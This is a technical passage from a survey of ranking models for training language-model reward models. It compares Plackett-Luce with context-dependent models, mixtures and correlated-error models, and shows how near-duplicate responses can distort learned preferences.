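*Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2019) compares Plackett-Luce with models that relax IIA. It uses 5,000 complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi and ballots from three Irish constituencies in 2002: 43,942 from Dublin North, 29,988 from Dublin West and 64,081 from Meath. Each constituency had 9 to 14 candidates, and voters could rank as many as they liked. The paper also uses PREF-SOC, a collection of ten smaller datasets of complete rankings.

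The table gives the average loss per held-out ranking, so lower is better. Contextual repeated selection (CRS) lets an item's score depend on which other items remain. PCMC derives choice probabilities from a Markov chain.

| Dataset | Plackett-Luce | CRS | PCMC | Plackett-Luce, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 13.91 | 14.13 |
| Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 8.15 | 8.69 |
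| Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 6.12 | 6.60 |
| Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 8.05 | 8.71 |
| PREF-SOC | 5.52 | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.59 |

The standard errors are about 0.02 for sushi and the elections, and about 0.1 for PREF-SOC. For sushi, a model that gives all ten kinds equal scores has a loss of $\log 10!$, or 15.10. Plackett-Luce reduces this loss by 0.86 and CRS reduces it by 1.63, so Plackett-Luce achieves only about half of CRS's improvement. CRS gives a typical held-out sushi ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett-Luce does.

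The direction of ranking matters less. Sushi rankings fit slightly better from worst to best, but the gain of 0.11 is small compared with the gain from CRS. The election rankings fit better from best to worst, though this comparison is less reliable because many ballots leave candidates unranked.

*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) repeats the Plackett-Luce and CRS results, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It also breaks down the election losses by place. CRS and Plackett-Luce predict first choices about equally well, and CRS improves on Plackett-Luce most in the places just below first. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop. This fits the example of divided annotators, whose first choice reveals their side and so helps predict their second.

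These comparisons do not identify which assumption fails. CRS might be modelling real context effects, or it might be inferring the voter's party from the remaining candidates. The data also cover only a few items that thousands of people ranked, whereas a reward model must score new responses to new prompts. Still, if Plackett-Luce fits sushi rankings this poorly, a developer has little reason to assume it fits response rankings well.

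### Top choices and complete rankings in PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) had 530 participants from 52 countries talk to four language models side by side and then rank them, in each of four conversation domains. One model was the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two were versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences, one on everyone's pooled preferences and one with an adjustment for each participant. The fourth received information about the participant in its prompt.

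The researchers analysed the same rankings by top choice and by complete order. The table gives the odds of each model against the original, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Top choices | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.60 (1.42–1.82) | 1.30 (1.20–1.41) |
| Personalised fine-tuning | 1.70 (1.51–1.92) | 1.40 (1.30–1.51) |
| Personal information in prompt | 0.80 (0.70–0.93) | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) |

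Kirk and colleagues' description of the conclusions as "substantively identical" is fair for the order of the models, but the odds for the fine-tuned models differ, and under Plackett-Luce they should agree. On the score scale, the advantage over the original model is 44% smaller in the complete rankings for pooled fine-tuning and 37% smaller for personalised fine-tuning. Each difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Because they come from the same rankings, the true uncertainty is probably smaller and the evidence against Plackett-Luce stronger.

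The discrepancy resembles the shrinking estimates in the economic surveys and has as many possible causes. One cause specific to this design is that every ranking concerned different conversations, and a model that does well on one topic may do badly on another. The models' worths therefore vary between rankings even if all participants have the same tastes. A reward model that scores each response separately could account for some of this variation.

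The effect on the predicted probabilities is modest. The predicted probability that participants rank the personalised model first is 33% using the odds from top choices and 31% using the odds from complete rankings. Either analysis could be used to choose among the four models, but the difference matters more for estimating score gaps accurately.

PRISM-X also provides evidence on whether participants share the same worths. Personalised fine-tuning did not significantly beat pooled fine-tuning in the rankings, and its lead in ratings was only 1.5 points out of 100. Either stable differences in taste were small or the personalised method learned little about them. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the best model only 69% of the time, so some disagreement between annotators is noise that separate scores for each person would not remove.

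### Diagnostics from survival analysis

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the full-ranking loss is also the standard loss for the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. Each time a patient dies, the model gives the probability that this patient, rather than any other still alive, would be the one to die. Multiplying these probabilities gives Cox's partial likelihood, which has the same formula as Plackett-Luce. A response's place in the ranking corresponds to a patient's place in the order of deaths, and the responses still unranked correspond to the surviving patients.

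In the alarm-clock example from the first section, a clock's hazard is its rate of ringing at a given moment if it has not rung yet. In the Cox model, the hazards can all rise and fall together over time, since this doesn't affect the order, but their ratios must stay constant. A polarising response breaks this rule. If half the annotators love it and half hate it, its clock tends to ring either very early or very late, so its hazard is high at first and low later. Nagpal warns that Plackett-Luce will therefore probably misestimate preferences on polarising topics.

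Nagpal's formulas treat utility itself as the survival time, so the response with the lowest utility leaves first, which gives the worst-first model. For the usual Plackett-Luce model, survival time must instead decrease as utility increases, so that the best response leaves first.

Survival analysts test for constant ratios by checking whether a feature's effect changes over time. For rankings, the stage takes the place of time and the score can serve as the feature. At each stage, subtract the score that the model expected from the score of the response that the annotator chose:

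$$e_k=s_{\pi_k}-\sum_{i \text{ remaining}}p_k(i)\,s_i$$

This is a version of the Schoenfeld residual from survival analysis. If Plackett-Luce holds and the scores are right, its average is zero at every stage. A negative average means that annotators chose low-scoring responses more often than predicted. For the tired annotators in the worked example, the average at the second stage is −0.13 when A has come first. The residual is also the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the stage's multiplier $\lambda_k$, evaluated at 1, so a negative average means that lowering the multiplier below 1 would improve the fit.

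### A procedure for preference data

Most response sets have only one ranking, so a developer cannot estimate separate scores for each set at each stage. A trained reward model lets the developer pool the sets.

1. Train the reward model on some of the prompts with the full-ranking loss, and score the responses to the rest.
2. On the held-out rankings, fit one multiplier for each stage by minimising that stage's softmax loss. If all the multipliers are about equal but below 1, the model is overconfident. If they differ between stages, the rankings may not fit Plackett-Luce.
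3. Check whether the stage or the number of remaining responses is responsible. The second choice from a set of four and the first choice from a set of three both have three candidates. If the developer assigns set sizes at random, Plackett-Luce implies the same multiplier for both.
4. Show random pairs from the held-out sets to other annotators. Compare how often the higher-scoring response wins in these comparisons and in the complete rankings, using the same pairs for both.
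5. Reverse the training rankings, train a second model and compare the two held-out losses. Both models assign probabilities to the same complete rankings, so the losses are directly comparable.
6. Fit separate multipliers or separate final layers for groups of annotators, and see whether the held-out loss falls.
7. Simulate rankings from the first model for all the prompts, retrain on the simulated training rankings and repeat the checks. Do this several times to see how large the differences can be when Plackett-Luce is true.

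The simulation in the last step helps avoid rejecting Plackett-Luce when it actually holds. After the strongest responses are removed, the remaining scores are often close together, so errors in the reward model are large relative to the gaps. This can lower the later multipliers even if annotators follow Plackett-Luce exactly. Retraining only the last layer keeps the simulation's compute manageable but leaves out errors from the rest of the network.

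With enough rankings, even a trivial departure from Plackett-Luce becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters too. If separate multipliers lower the held-out loss by 0.01 per ranking, they raise the probability of a typical ranking by only 1%, whereas CRS more than doubles that probability on the sushi data.

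## What each loss learns when Plackett-Luce is wrong

When rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce, more data won't correct the model's probabilities, but it does make their errors predictable. Suppose annotators' rankings are independent draws from a distribution $q$, and a developer fits the scores $s$ of a model $p_s$ by maximum likelihood. The expected log loss exceeds the lowest value any distribution could achieve by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and $p_s$. As the data grow, the fitted scores therefore approach those that minimize this divergence, provided only one distribution in the model family does so. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites White (1982) for this link between likelihood and divergence.

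The same reasoning covers all three log losses, but each minimises a different divergence. For the top-choice loss, it is the divergence between the true and predicted first-place probabilities. For the pair-splitting loss, it is a sum of divergences, one for each pair. If the developer collects comparisons separately instead of splitting rankings, Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compare it. For the full-ranking loss, the divergence is a sum over stages:

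$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_k)\big]$$

Here $q_k$ is the true distribution of the next choice given the places already filled, and $p_k$ is the softmax over the remaining responses. If Plackett-Luce holds, one set of scores reduces all these divergences to zero, so the losses agree. If it doesn't, each loss trades off the divergences differently and leads to different scores.

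The gradients derived in earlier sections show which summary of the data each loss preserves in its fit. The top-choice loss matches how often each response comes first, and the pair-splitting loss matches each response's mean rank. The full-ranking loss matches each response's wins stage by stage, where the predicted number of wins depends on which competitors remain.

### Three answers from the same rankings

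Let A and A′ be near-duplicate responses and B a different one. Half the annotators put both duplicates above B, half put B first, and everyone orders A and A′ by a coin toss. The rankings AA′B, A′AB, BAA′ and BA′A then each have probability 1/4. B comes first half the time, and it ranks above A half the time.

If the duplicates each have worth 1 and B has worth $b$, the top-choice loss requires $b/(b+2)=1/2$, so $b=2$. All three responses have a mean rank of 2, so the pair-splitting loss gives $b=1$.

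For the full-ranking loss, count the stages that B wins. It wins the first stage in half the rankings and never wins a later one against a competitor. The model predicts a win with probability $b/(b+2)$ at the first stage. In the other half of the rankings, B also faces the remaining duplicate at the second stage, where its predicted probability is $b/(b+1)$. Setting predicted wins equal to actual wins gives

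$$\frac{b}{b+2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{b}{b+1}=\frac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2b^2+b-2=0$$

The positive root is $b=(\sqrt{17}-1)/4$, about 0.781. The same data therefore put B first, level or last, depending on the loss.

| Loss | Worth of B | B comes first (true value 0.500) | B beats A (true value 0.500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Pair-splitting | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Full-ranking | 0.781 | 0.281 | 0.438 |

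No value of $b$ gets both probabilities right, because the first requires a worth of 2 and the second a worth of 1. The top-choice and pair-splitting losses each get one of them right, but the full-ranking loss gets both wrong, and its worth for B does not lie between the other two. B loses twice when a duplicate comes first, because the other duplicate always comes second, but it wins only once when it comes first, because it is then removed from the remaining choices.

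The full-ranking loss gives the best Plackett-Luce model of the complete rankings, but that model is barely better than equal scores. Its expected loss is 1.78, compared with 1.79 for equal scores, 1.94 for the worths from the top-choice loss, and 1.39 for the true distribution.

More duplicates widen the disagreement. Suppose annotators rank B either first or last and order the duplicates at random. The table shows the share of annotators who must rank B first for B to get the highest score.

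| Near-duplicates competing with B | Top-choice | Pair-splitting | Full-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| 8 | 11% | 50% | 67% |

With eight duplicates, the top-choice loss favours a response that only an eighth of annotators prefer, while the full-ranking loss can reject one that 65% prefer. The pair-splitting loss follows the majority here because the pairwise probabilities happen to fit Bradley-Terry exactly.

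### Mean ranks and the Borda score

A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen competitor. When every annotator ranks all K responses, the score equals (K − mean rank) / (K − 1). It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century.

Training on pairs orders responses by Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* for a model that can assign any score to any response. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win probability equals its Borda score. The average weights each competitor by how often the developer samples it. Because this average rises with the response's own learned score, a higher Borda score always means a higher learned score.

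The model only has to match the averages, so it can get individual pairwise probabilities wrong and even reverse a majority. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and note the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Some developers replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training, which discards the size of each majority. The model then orders responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule rather than Borda.

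A learned score also doesn't measure the average strength of annotators' preferences. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the average of annotators' scores from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators. For example, suppose one annotator scores A above B by 4 and the other scores B above A by 1. A wins 62.5% of comparisons, and the learned gap is 0.51. If the annotators' gaps were 8 and 1.09 instead, the win rate and learned gap would be the same, but A's average lead would rise from 1.5 to 3.5.

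If every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model that can give each response any score always scores the preferred one higher. Real reward models cannot assign scores this freely, and they can reverse even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem of Ge and colleagues showing that this can happen when a network's features are fixed and only its last layer is trained, because the weights that best fit all the comparisons together may get that pair wrong. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses on pairs, so switching to another of these losses does not remove the risk.

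### The perverse-incentives argument

The best-known argument against using these models for language also relies on near-duplicates. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that a language model can learn to produce responses that most people reject, because its training assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

In this setting, responses come in two kinds, such as conservative and liberal commentary. Each person likes one kind, is indifferent between responses of that kind, and chooses among them at random. The base language model generates each set of responses, the annotator marks one favourite, and the reward model learns one score for each kind.

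Suppose 60% of people like the first kind, and a set contains two responses of that kind and one of the other. The first two each receive 30% of the choices and the third receives 40%. The top-choice loss reproduces these shares exactly by scoring the less popular kind higher by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. But training a language model to maximise these scores favours the less popular kind. With the usual DPO score and $\beta=0.1$, the gap multiplies the odds of the less popular response by about 18 relative to the reference model.

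Xu and colleagues derive when this happens with random response sets. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the base model generates the popular kind, and let $K\ge3$ be the size of the set. The reward model favours the unpopular kind if the popular kind's share of people is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}$$

This is the average share of popular responses in sets that contain both kinds. It is also how often a model that scores both kinds equally would predict a popular choice in those sets. If people choose the popular kind less often than that, training lowers its score.

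With two responses, the threshold $F$ is always 50%, so the popular kind wins. For $\zeta=0.8$, the threshold is 60% with three responses, 66% with four and 77% with nine. A base model that already prefers popular responses makes the failure more likely. The paper's simulations use a 60% majority and $\zeta=0.8$, and the trained models switch to the unpopular kind as the sets grow.

The proofs cover several ways to train a language model:

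| Method | Fails with pairs | Fails with three or more responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy optimisation | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| Inclusive learning | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | Yes | Not covered |

Inclusive learning scores each response by its log-probability, with no reference model in the score. Suppose there are two kinds of response and 60% of people prefer the first. The method then makes each response of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each response of the second. If there are ten responses of the first kind and a hundred of the second, the first kind's total probability is 15/115, or only 13%. SLiC fails for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues predict that both methods will favour long responses, because a long message has more equivalent phrasings than a short one. When trained on pairs, DPO avoids this problem because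 it measures each response's probability relative to the reference model.

They tested the argument on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. The researchers trained reward models on 800 response sets and tested them on 1,000 pairs, averaging over three runs. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when each response set had one answer of each type, but in less than 50% when each set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

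This result occurs because the near-duplicate GPT-4 answers split the choices between them. Each received about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer received about 30%. A model that reproduces these shares gives GPT-3.5 a 56% chance of beating a GPT-4 answer in a pair, although it actually wins about 30% of the time. The experiment shows that this failure can occur in a trained neural network, but it used deliberately lopsided sets and simulated annotators, so it doesn't measure how often human preference data produce the same reversal.

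Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice into pairs as a possible remedy. Whether this works depends on what annotators recorded. If they marked only a favourite, each pair compares that favourite with a response it beat. In the 30-30-40 example, the less popular response then beats each duplicate by 4 to 3, which is the original error. If annotators ranked the whole set, each duplicate beats the less popular response by 6 to 4, and the pair-splitting loss recovers those odds.

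Complete rankings alone don't guarantee correct choice probabilities, because the result also depends on the loss. On the same population, the full-ranking loss gives the less popular response a worth of 0.5 relative to each duplicate. That is the correct order, but the response's predicted chance is 20% for ranking first and 33% for beating a given duplicate, when both are actually 40%.

Procaccia and colleagues note that the earlier results mainly concern two types of people and comparisons among three responses. Their own analysis covers more varied annotators and finds that near-duplicates can distort training on pairs too. A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so adding a duplicate can change the order of the scores. Suppose 50% of annotators rank three responses CBA from best to worst, 30% rank them BAC and 20% rank them ACB. C wins an average of 1.2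 comparisons per ranking and B wins 1.1, so C gets the higher score. B beats A in 80% of the rankings, while C beats A in only 50%. If a near-duplicate of A is added, those wins count twice. B's average rises to 1.9 and C's to 1.7, which reverses their order even though no annotator's preference between B and C has changed.

### A third option that reverses the policy's choice

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, showed a similar reversal in a trained language model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, and trained it on the preferences of a simulated population. Two fifths of the population ranked red first, green second and blue last. The other three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last.

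Each training set contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers drew two colours and one person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. They then applied standard RLHF. When only red and blue were available, the trained model almost always answered blue, as the majority wanted, but when green was also available, it almost always answered red.

Counting wins over five people gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the true pairwise probabilities shows how far the individual predictions can be from the truth:

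| Pair | True probability | Learned from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Red over green | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Blue over green | 0.60 | 0.78 |

All three learned pairwise probabilities are wrong, and one reverses the majority preference. The full-ranking loss would also put red first, predicting a 53% chance of first place instead of the true 40%. Only the top-choice loss would put blue first, at the correct 60%.

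Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green acts as a slightly worse version of red. In the coin-toss example, where pair-splitting worked, neither duplicate gained from the other's presence, but here red gains a unanimous win over green. Blue would need the support of more than two thirds of the population to overcome that advantage. A good answer could gain the same advantage if the response set also contains a clumsier copy of it.

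Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a different target, the maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Comparing two distributions means drawing one response from each and checking which one people prefer. If one response wins a majority against every other, the maximal lottery always selects it. They approximated the lottery by training a second copy of Gemma with self-play, in which the model's own responses compete. This copy answered blue almost every time, with or without green.

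Another experiment used a population whose majority preferences form a cycle. The self-play model produced each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained against a reward model settled on green. All three ranking losses would give the colours equal scores here, so that result came from training noise, not a preference for green.

The simulation confirms that reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in Borda scores into a near-certain choice, but it doesn't establish that the choice is a mistake. Nobody ranks red last, while two fifths of the population rank blue last, so someone who values compromise could defend red, the answer that Maura-Rivero and colleagues count as a failure. Their alternative is the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies of a response leave this lottery unchanged, but approximate copies can change it no matter how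 close they are. The lottery's probabilities are also how often the model should give each response, not how often people would choose it.

A theoretical result by Xiao and colleagues, cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), runs counter to the claim that reward models ignore majorities. It says that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The colour simulation doesn't meet this condition, since it had almost 700 labels for each pair. Most preference datasets come closer, because few pairs receive a second label. But a reward model pools similar pairs across prompts, so it may still have to reconcile disagreements like those in the simulation.

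### Matching the loss to the probability

The best loss depends on which probability the developer will use. The top-choice loss suits an application that shows users four suggestions, if the developer needs the chance that they pick each one. Training on pairs is better for predicting the winner of a direct comparison, although it recovers the pairwise probabilities exactly only if they fit Bradley-Terry. The full-ranking loss suits a developer who needs probabilities for complete rankings and accepts the closest approximation. A developer who has complete rankings can train a separate last layer for each purpose on the same data.

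The objection is that this makes the probabilities depend on which responses the developer happened to sample. In the near-duplicates example, suppose that half the training sets contain all three responses and the rest contain B and one duplicate, and that B is the top choice half the time in both kinds of set. A model that gives the duplicates the same score would need B's worth to be 2 times that of each duplicate in the larger sets, but equal to it in the smaller ones. Minimising the top-choice loss on the mixture gives a ratio of $\sqrt2$, so the model predicts that B is the top choice 41% of the time in the larger sets and 59% in the smaller ones, instead of 50% in both.

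This objection is serious for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model and therefore the responses being compared. A score learned from the old model's responses may not predict choices among the new ones. But the objection doesn't favor the full-ranking loss, whose scores also depend on the number of duplicates. A developer who uses the top-choice loss should therefore train and test on sets of the same size and from the same source as in the application, and collect new rankings when the language model changes substantially. For direct comparisons, showing annotators separate pairs prevents other responses from influencing each judgement, but the choice of pairs still affects the scores whenever Bradley-Terry doesn't hold.

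## Models that relax the Plackett-Luce assumptions

When rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce, changing the loss only changes which choice probabilities are wrong. To get them all right, a developer needs a model that can express the true ranking distribution. Each of the four alternatives in the table drops one Plackett-Luce assumption and includes Plackett-Luce as a special case. The counts are for a single set of K responses that many annotators rank.

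| Model | Assumption dropped | Free parameters | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | None | $K-1$ | 3 | 8 |
| Separate scale for each stage | Equal noise at every stage | $2K-3$ | 5 | 15 |
| Mixture of two groups | Shared worths | $2K-1$ | 7 | 17 |
| Correlated errors | Independent noise | $(K-1)(K+2)/2$ | 9 | 44 |
| Contextual repeated selection | IIA | $K(K-1)-1$ | 11 | 71 |
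| Any ranking distribution | All | $K!-1$ | 23 | 362,879 |

The log loss on complete rankings is proper however large the family of distributions is, so with unlimited data, a family that contains the true distribution gives the correct probabilities. Enlarging the family never raises the expected loss in this limit. With $n$ rankings of the set, each extra parameter adds roughly $1/(2n)$ to the expected loss on new rankings, so a parameter is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

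### Mixtures for annotators who disagree

A mixture assumes that annotators belong to $G$ groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce scores. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of annotators and has scores $s^{(g)}$, then

$$P(\pi)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\alpha_g\,P_{\text{PL}}(\pi;s^{(g)})$$

In the earlier divided population, half the annotators have worths 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have 1, 3 and 6. The best single Plackett-Luce model has an expected loss of 1.78, barely below the 1.79 that equal scores give. A mixture of two Plackett-Luce models can match the true distribution, which has a loss of 1.74.

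The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation, which repeats three steps:

1. For each ranking, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
2. Set each group's share to the average of its probabilities.
3. Update each group's scores with the full-ranking loss, weighting each ranking by its probability of coming from that group.

In the example, the ranking ABC has probability 0.450 in one group and 0.033 in the other. At the true scores, an ABC ranking therefore counts 93% towards the first group and 7% towards the second. The mixture's loss is not convex in the scores, so fitting from different starting points can lead to different solutions.

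Different mixes of annotator groups can produce exactly the same distribution of rankings. Suppose B and C have equal worths in every group. In one population, 11/56 of annotators (about 20%) put A first with probability 0.1, and the rest do so with probability 0.5. In another, 17/56 (about 30%) put A first with probability 0.7, and the rest do so with probability 0.3. Each of the six possible rankings then has the same probability in both populations, with A first 42% of the time, second 30% and last 28%. Only the second population has a group that strongly favours A, but collecting one ranking from each annotator cannot reveal that group, however many annotators there are.

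Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that such ambiguities exist whenever $K\le 2G-1$. Their construction gives all but one response equal worths, as in the example, so only the remaining response's place carries information. There are at most $2G-1$ places, so the place probabilities of $2G$ different groups must be linearly dependent. With suitable weights, $G$ of the groups then produce the same distribution as the other $G$.

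Four responses are enough to identify two groups. For larger mixtures, Zhao and colleagues prove only that ambiguous cases make up a negligible fraction of all possible parameters when there are $K \geq 6$ responses and $G \leq \lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups. Nine responses therefore support up to six groups in this weaker sense. They warn that an earlier analysis of Irish voters, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates, meets neither condition, so other blocs might explain the votes equally well.

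The log loss is still proper for ranking probabilities despite this ambiguity, because both mixtures give each ranking the same probability. The ambiguity matters if the developer wants to interpret the groups or train a separate language model for each.

Partial rankings make identification harder. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that lists of the top two responses cannot identify two groups in general, but that top-three lists can, as can top-two lists combined with separate pairwise comparisons.

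A developer who knows which annotator produced each ranking can assign annotators, rather than individual rankings, to groups. One ABC ranking favours the first group by 13.5 to 1. If the same annotator's ranking of another set favours that group equally, the combined odds are 182 to 1. Knowing the annotator also helps to separate groups that cannot be separated using single rankings.

### MoPLEx

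*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures to language-model data. Each group has its own adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared language model, and the scores are DPO's implicit scores. In a synthetic test with rankings of two to eight responses, pairwise comparisons did no better than chance at recovering three or four groups, but longer rankings could separate them.

MoPLEx lengthens short rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them, unordered, below the responses that annotators ranked. It then trains on the top-k likelihood. No annotator judges the extra responses, but when Li and colleagues scored them with trained ranking models, over 81% fell below the original responses and none reached the top two places.

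They prove that enough extra responses with distinct scores make the groups identifiable. But the proof uses the probabilities of all top-k lists from the enlarged set, including lists in which a generated response ranks highly. The training labels always put those responses last, so these probabilities cannot be estimated from the data. The labels also bias the model, because the log loss recovers the distribution of the training labels, including the invented placement of the generated responses.

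Scoring every response with every adapter is expensive, so MoPLEx computes exact scores for only a few anchor responses. It estimates each remaining score from an anchor's gradient:

$$s(y)\approx s(y_0)+\nabla s(y_0)\cdot\big(h(y)-h(y_0)\big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the anchor and $h$ is the numerical representation of the text that enters the network. MoPLEx averages the estimates from all the anchors and backpropagates only through the exact scores.

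Li and colleagues report errors below 5% on models with up to 34 billion parameters. These are squared relative errors, so a reported error of 4.8% corresponds to a typical error of about 22% of the score. For a score of 5, an error of that size changes the odds by a factor of about three. The approximation still worked well for ordering responses. In one comparison, it halved the running time and cut memory use to a third with similar performance.

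The main tests used AI-graded UltraFeedback rankings, grouped by four criteria including honesty and helpfulness, and pairwise comparisons from 12 simulated personas. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Group, UltraFeedback | Group, personas | Pair order, UltraFeedback | Pair order, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Best Bradley-Terry mixture | 27.2 | 19.6 | 60.6 | 53.2 |
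| Best single model | – | – | 63.3 | 57.7 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the mixture with a single model lowered pair accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%. Removing the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%, and splitting the rankings into pairs to 71.6%. The standard deviations are two to three points over three runs, so the evidence is strongest for the mixture. But the researchers kept only prompts on which the four criteria gave different rankings, which favours mixtures. The developer can assign a ranking to a group only after seeing the ranking, so predictions for a new annotator must average over groups. These accuracies do not measure how well calibrated that average is.

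### Scores that depend on the competitors

Contextual repeated selection (CRS) drops IIA but still builds a ranking one choice at a time. Each remaining response $j$ shifts the score of response $i$ by an amount $u_{ij}$, so for a remaining set $S$,

$$P_S(i)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}u_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{l\in S}\exp\big(\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne l}u_{lj}\big)}$$

Setting $u_{ij}=-s_j$ recovers Plackett-Luce. Each response's total is then its own score minus the sum of all the remaining scores, and that sum cancels.

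With three responses, CRS has five free parameters, as many as an unrestricted ranking distribution. It can match any distribution in which every ranking has positive probability, and can come arbitrarily close to the near-duplicate example in the previous section, which Plackett-Luce fits badly.

With four or more responses, CRS still restricts the ranking distribution because it ignores the order of the responses already chosen. Once A and B have taken the top two places, CRS predicts the same split between C and D whether A or B came first. If annotators belong to groups with different preferences, the order of A and B can indicate an annotator's group and so help predict how they rank C and D.

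To save parameters, Seshadri and colleagues also write each shift as a product of two vectors of length $r$, $u_{ij}=c_j\cdot t_i$. This takes $2Kr$ parameters, fewer than the full model only if $r$ is below $(K-1)/2$. The factorised model's loss is not convex, unlike the full model's. On the sushi rankings, CRS had a lower held-out loss than Plackett-Luce, by 0.30 with $r=1$, 0.67 with $r=4$ and 0.77 with $r=8$. The full CRS model for ten items has 80 more parameters than Plackett-Luce. With 4,000 training rankings, estimating these should raise held-out loss by only about 0.01, far less than the 0.77 improvement.

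CRS needs more data than Plackett-Luce when few annotators rank each set. For $K$ items and $n$ rankings, Seshadri and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the estimated parameters by a multiple of $K/n$ for Plackett-Luce and $K^7/n$ for CRS. They attribute the $K^7$ factor largely to a weakness in their proof, since the error in their simulations shrank roughly as $K^2/n$ for the full CRS model and $Kr/n$ for the factorised one.

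A developer cannot estimate a separate $u_{ij}$ for each pair of new model responses from a single ranking. A network could instead output the vectors $c_i$ and $t_i$ for each response and learn the shifts across prompts. The log loss would still be proper, but the developer would need to test on held-out prompts how well the learned shifts apply to new responses.

### Correlated errors

An annotator who misjudges a response may misjudge a similar response in the same way. To model this, add a shared source of error to the noisy scores:

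$$X_i=s_i+z_i+g_i$$

The $g_i$ are independent Gumbel errors, and the $z_i$ are Gaussian errors that can be correlated. The annotator ranks the responses by $X_i$. If two near-duplicate responses share most of their error, they tend to appear next to each other in the ranking.

For any fixed values of $z_i$, the model is Plackett-Luce with scores $s_i+z_i$. The ranking probability is therefore an average of Plackett-Luce probabilities over the distribution of $z$, and a developer can estimate this average by sampling $z$. The formula also describes annotators with different tastes, where $z_i$ is one annotator's departure from the average score. With only one ranking from each annotator, a developer cannot distinguish differences in taste from correlated mistakes.

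The engression model for rankings, from Shen and colleagues, uses a neural network that takes in features and random noise and produces one value per item. The model adds a little more noise to these values and sorts them to produce the ranking. If the network is linear in its inputs, the model reduces to one with correlated Gaussian errors. A flexible network can represent much more general ranking distributions.

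This model has no simple formula for the probability of a ranking, so Shen and colleagues train it with the energy score instead of the log loss. Write each ranking as a vector of ranks, $Y$ for the annotator's and $\hat Y$ and $\hat Y'$ for two random rankings from the model. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-\hat Y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat Y-\hat Y'\|$$

The first term rewards rankings close to the annotator's, and the second rewards spread, which keeps the model from always predicting the same ranking. The energy score is also strictly proper. Unlike the log loss, it penalises a predicted ranking less when it is closer to the annotator's. If the annotator ranks ABC, the distance is 1.41 to BAC and 2.83 to CBA. Sorting has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but averaging over the added noise makes the expected loss smooth. Comparing the losses of rankings produced by different noise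 values gives an estimate of the gradient.

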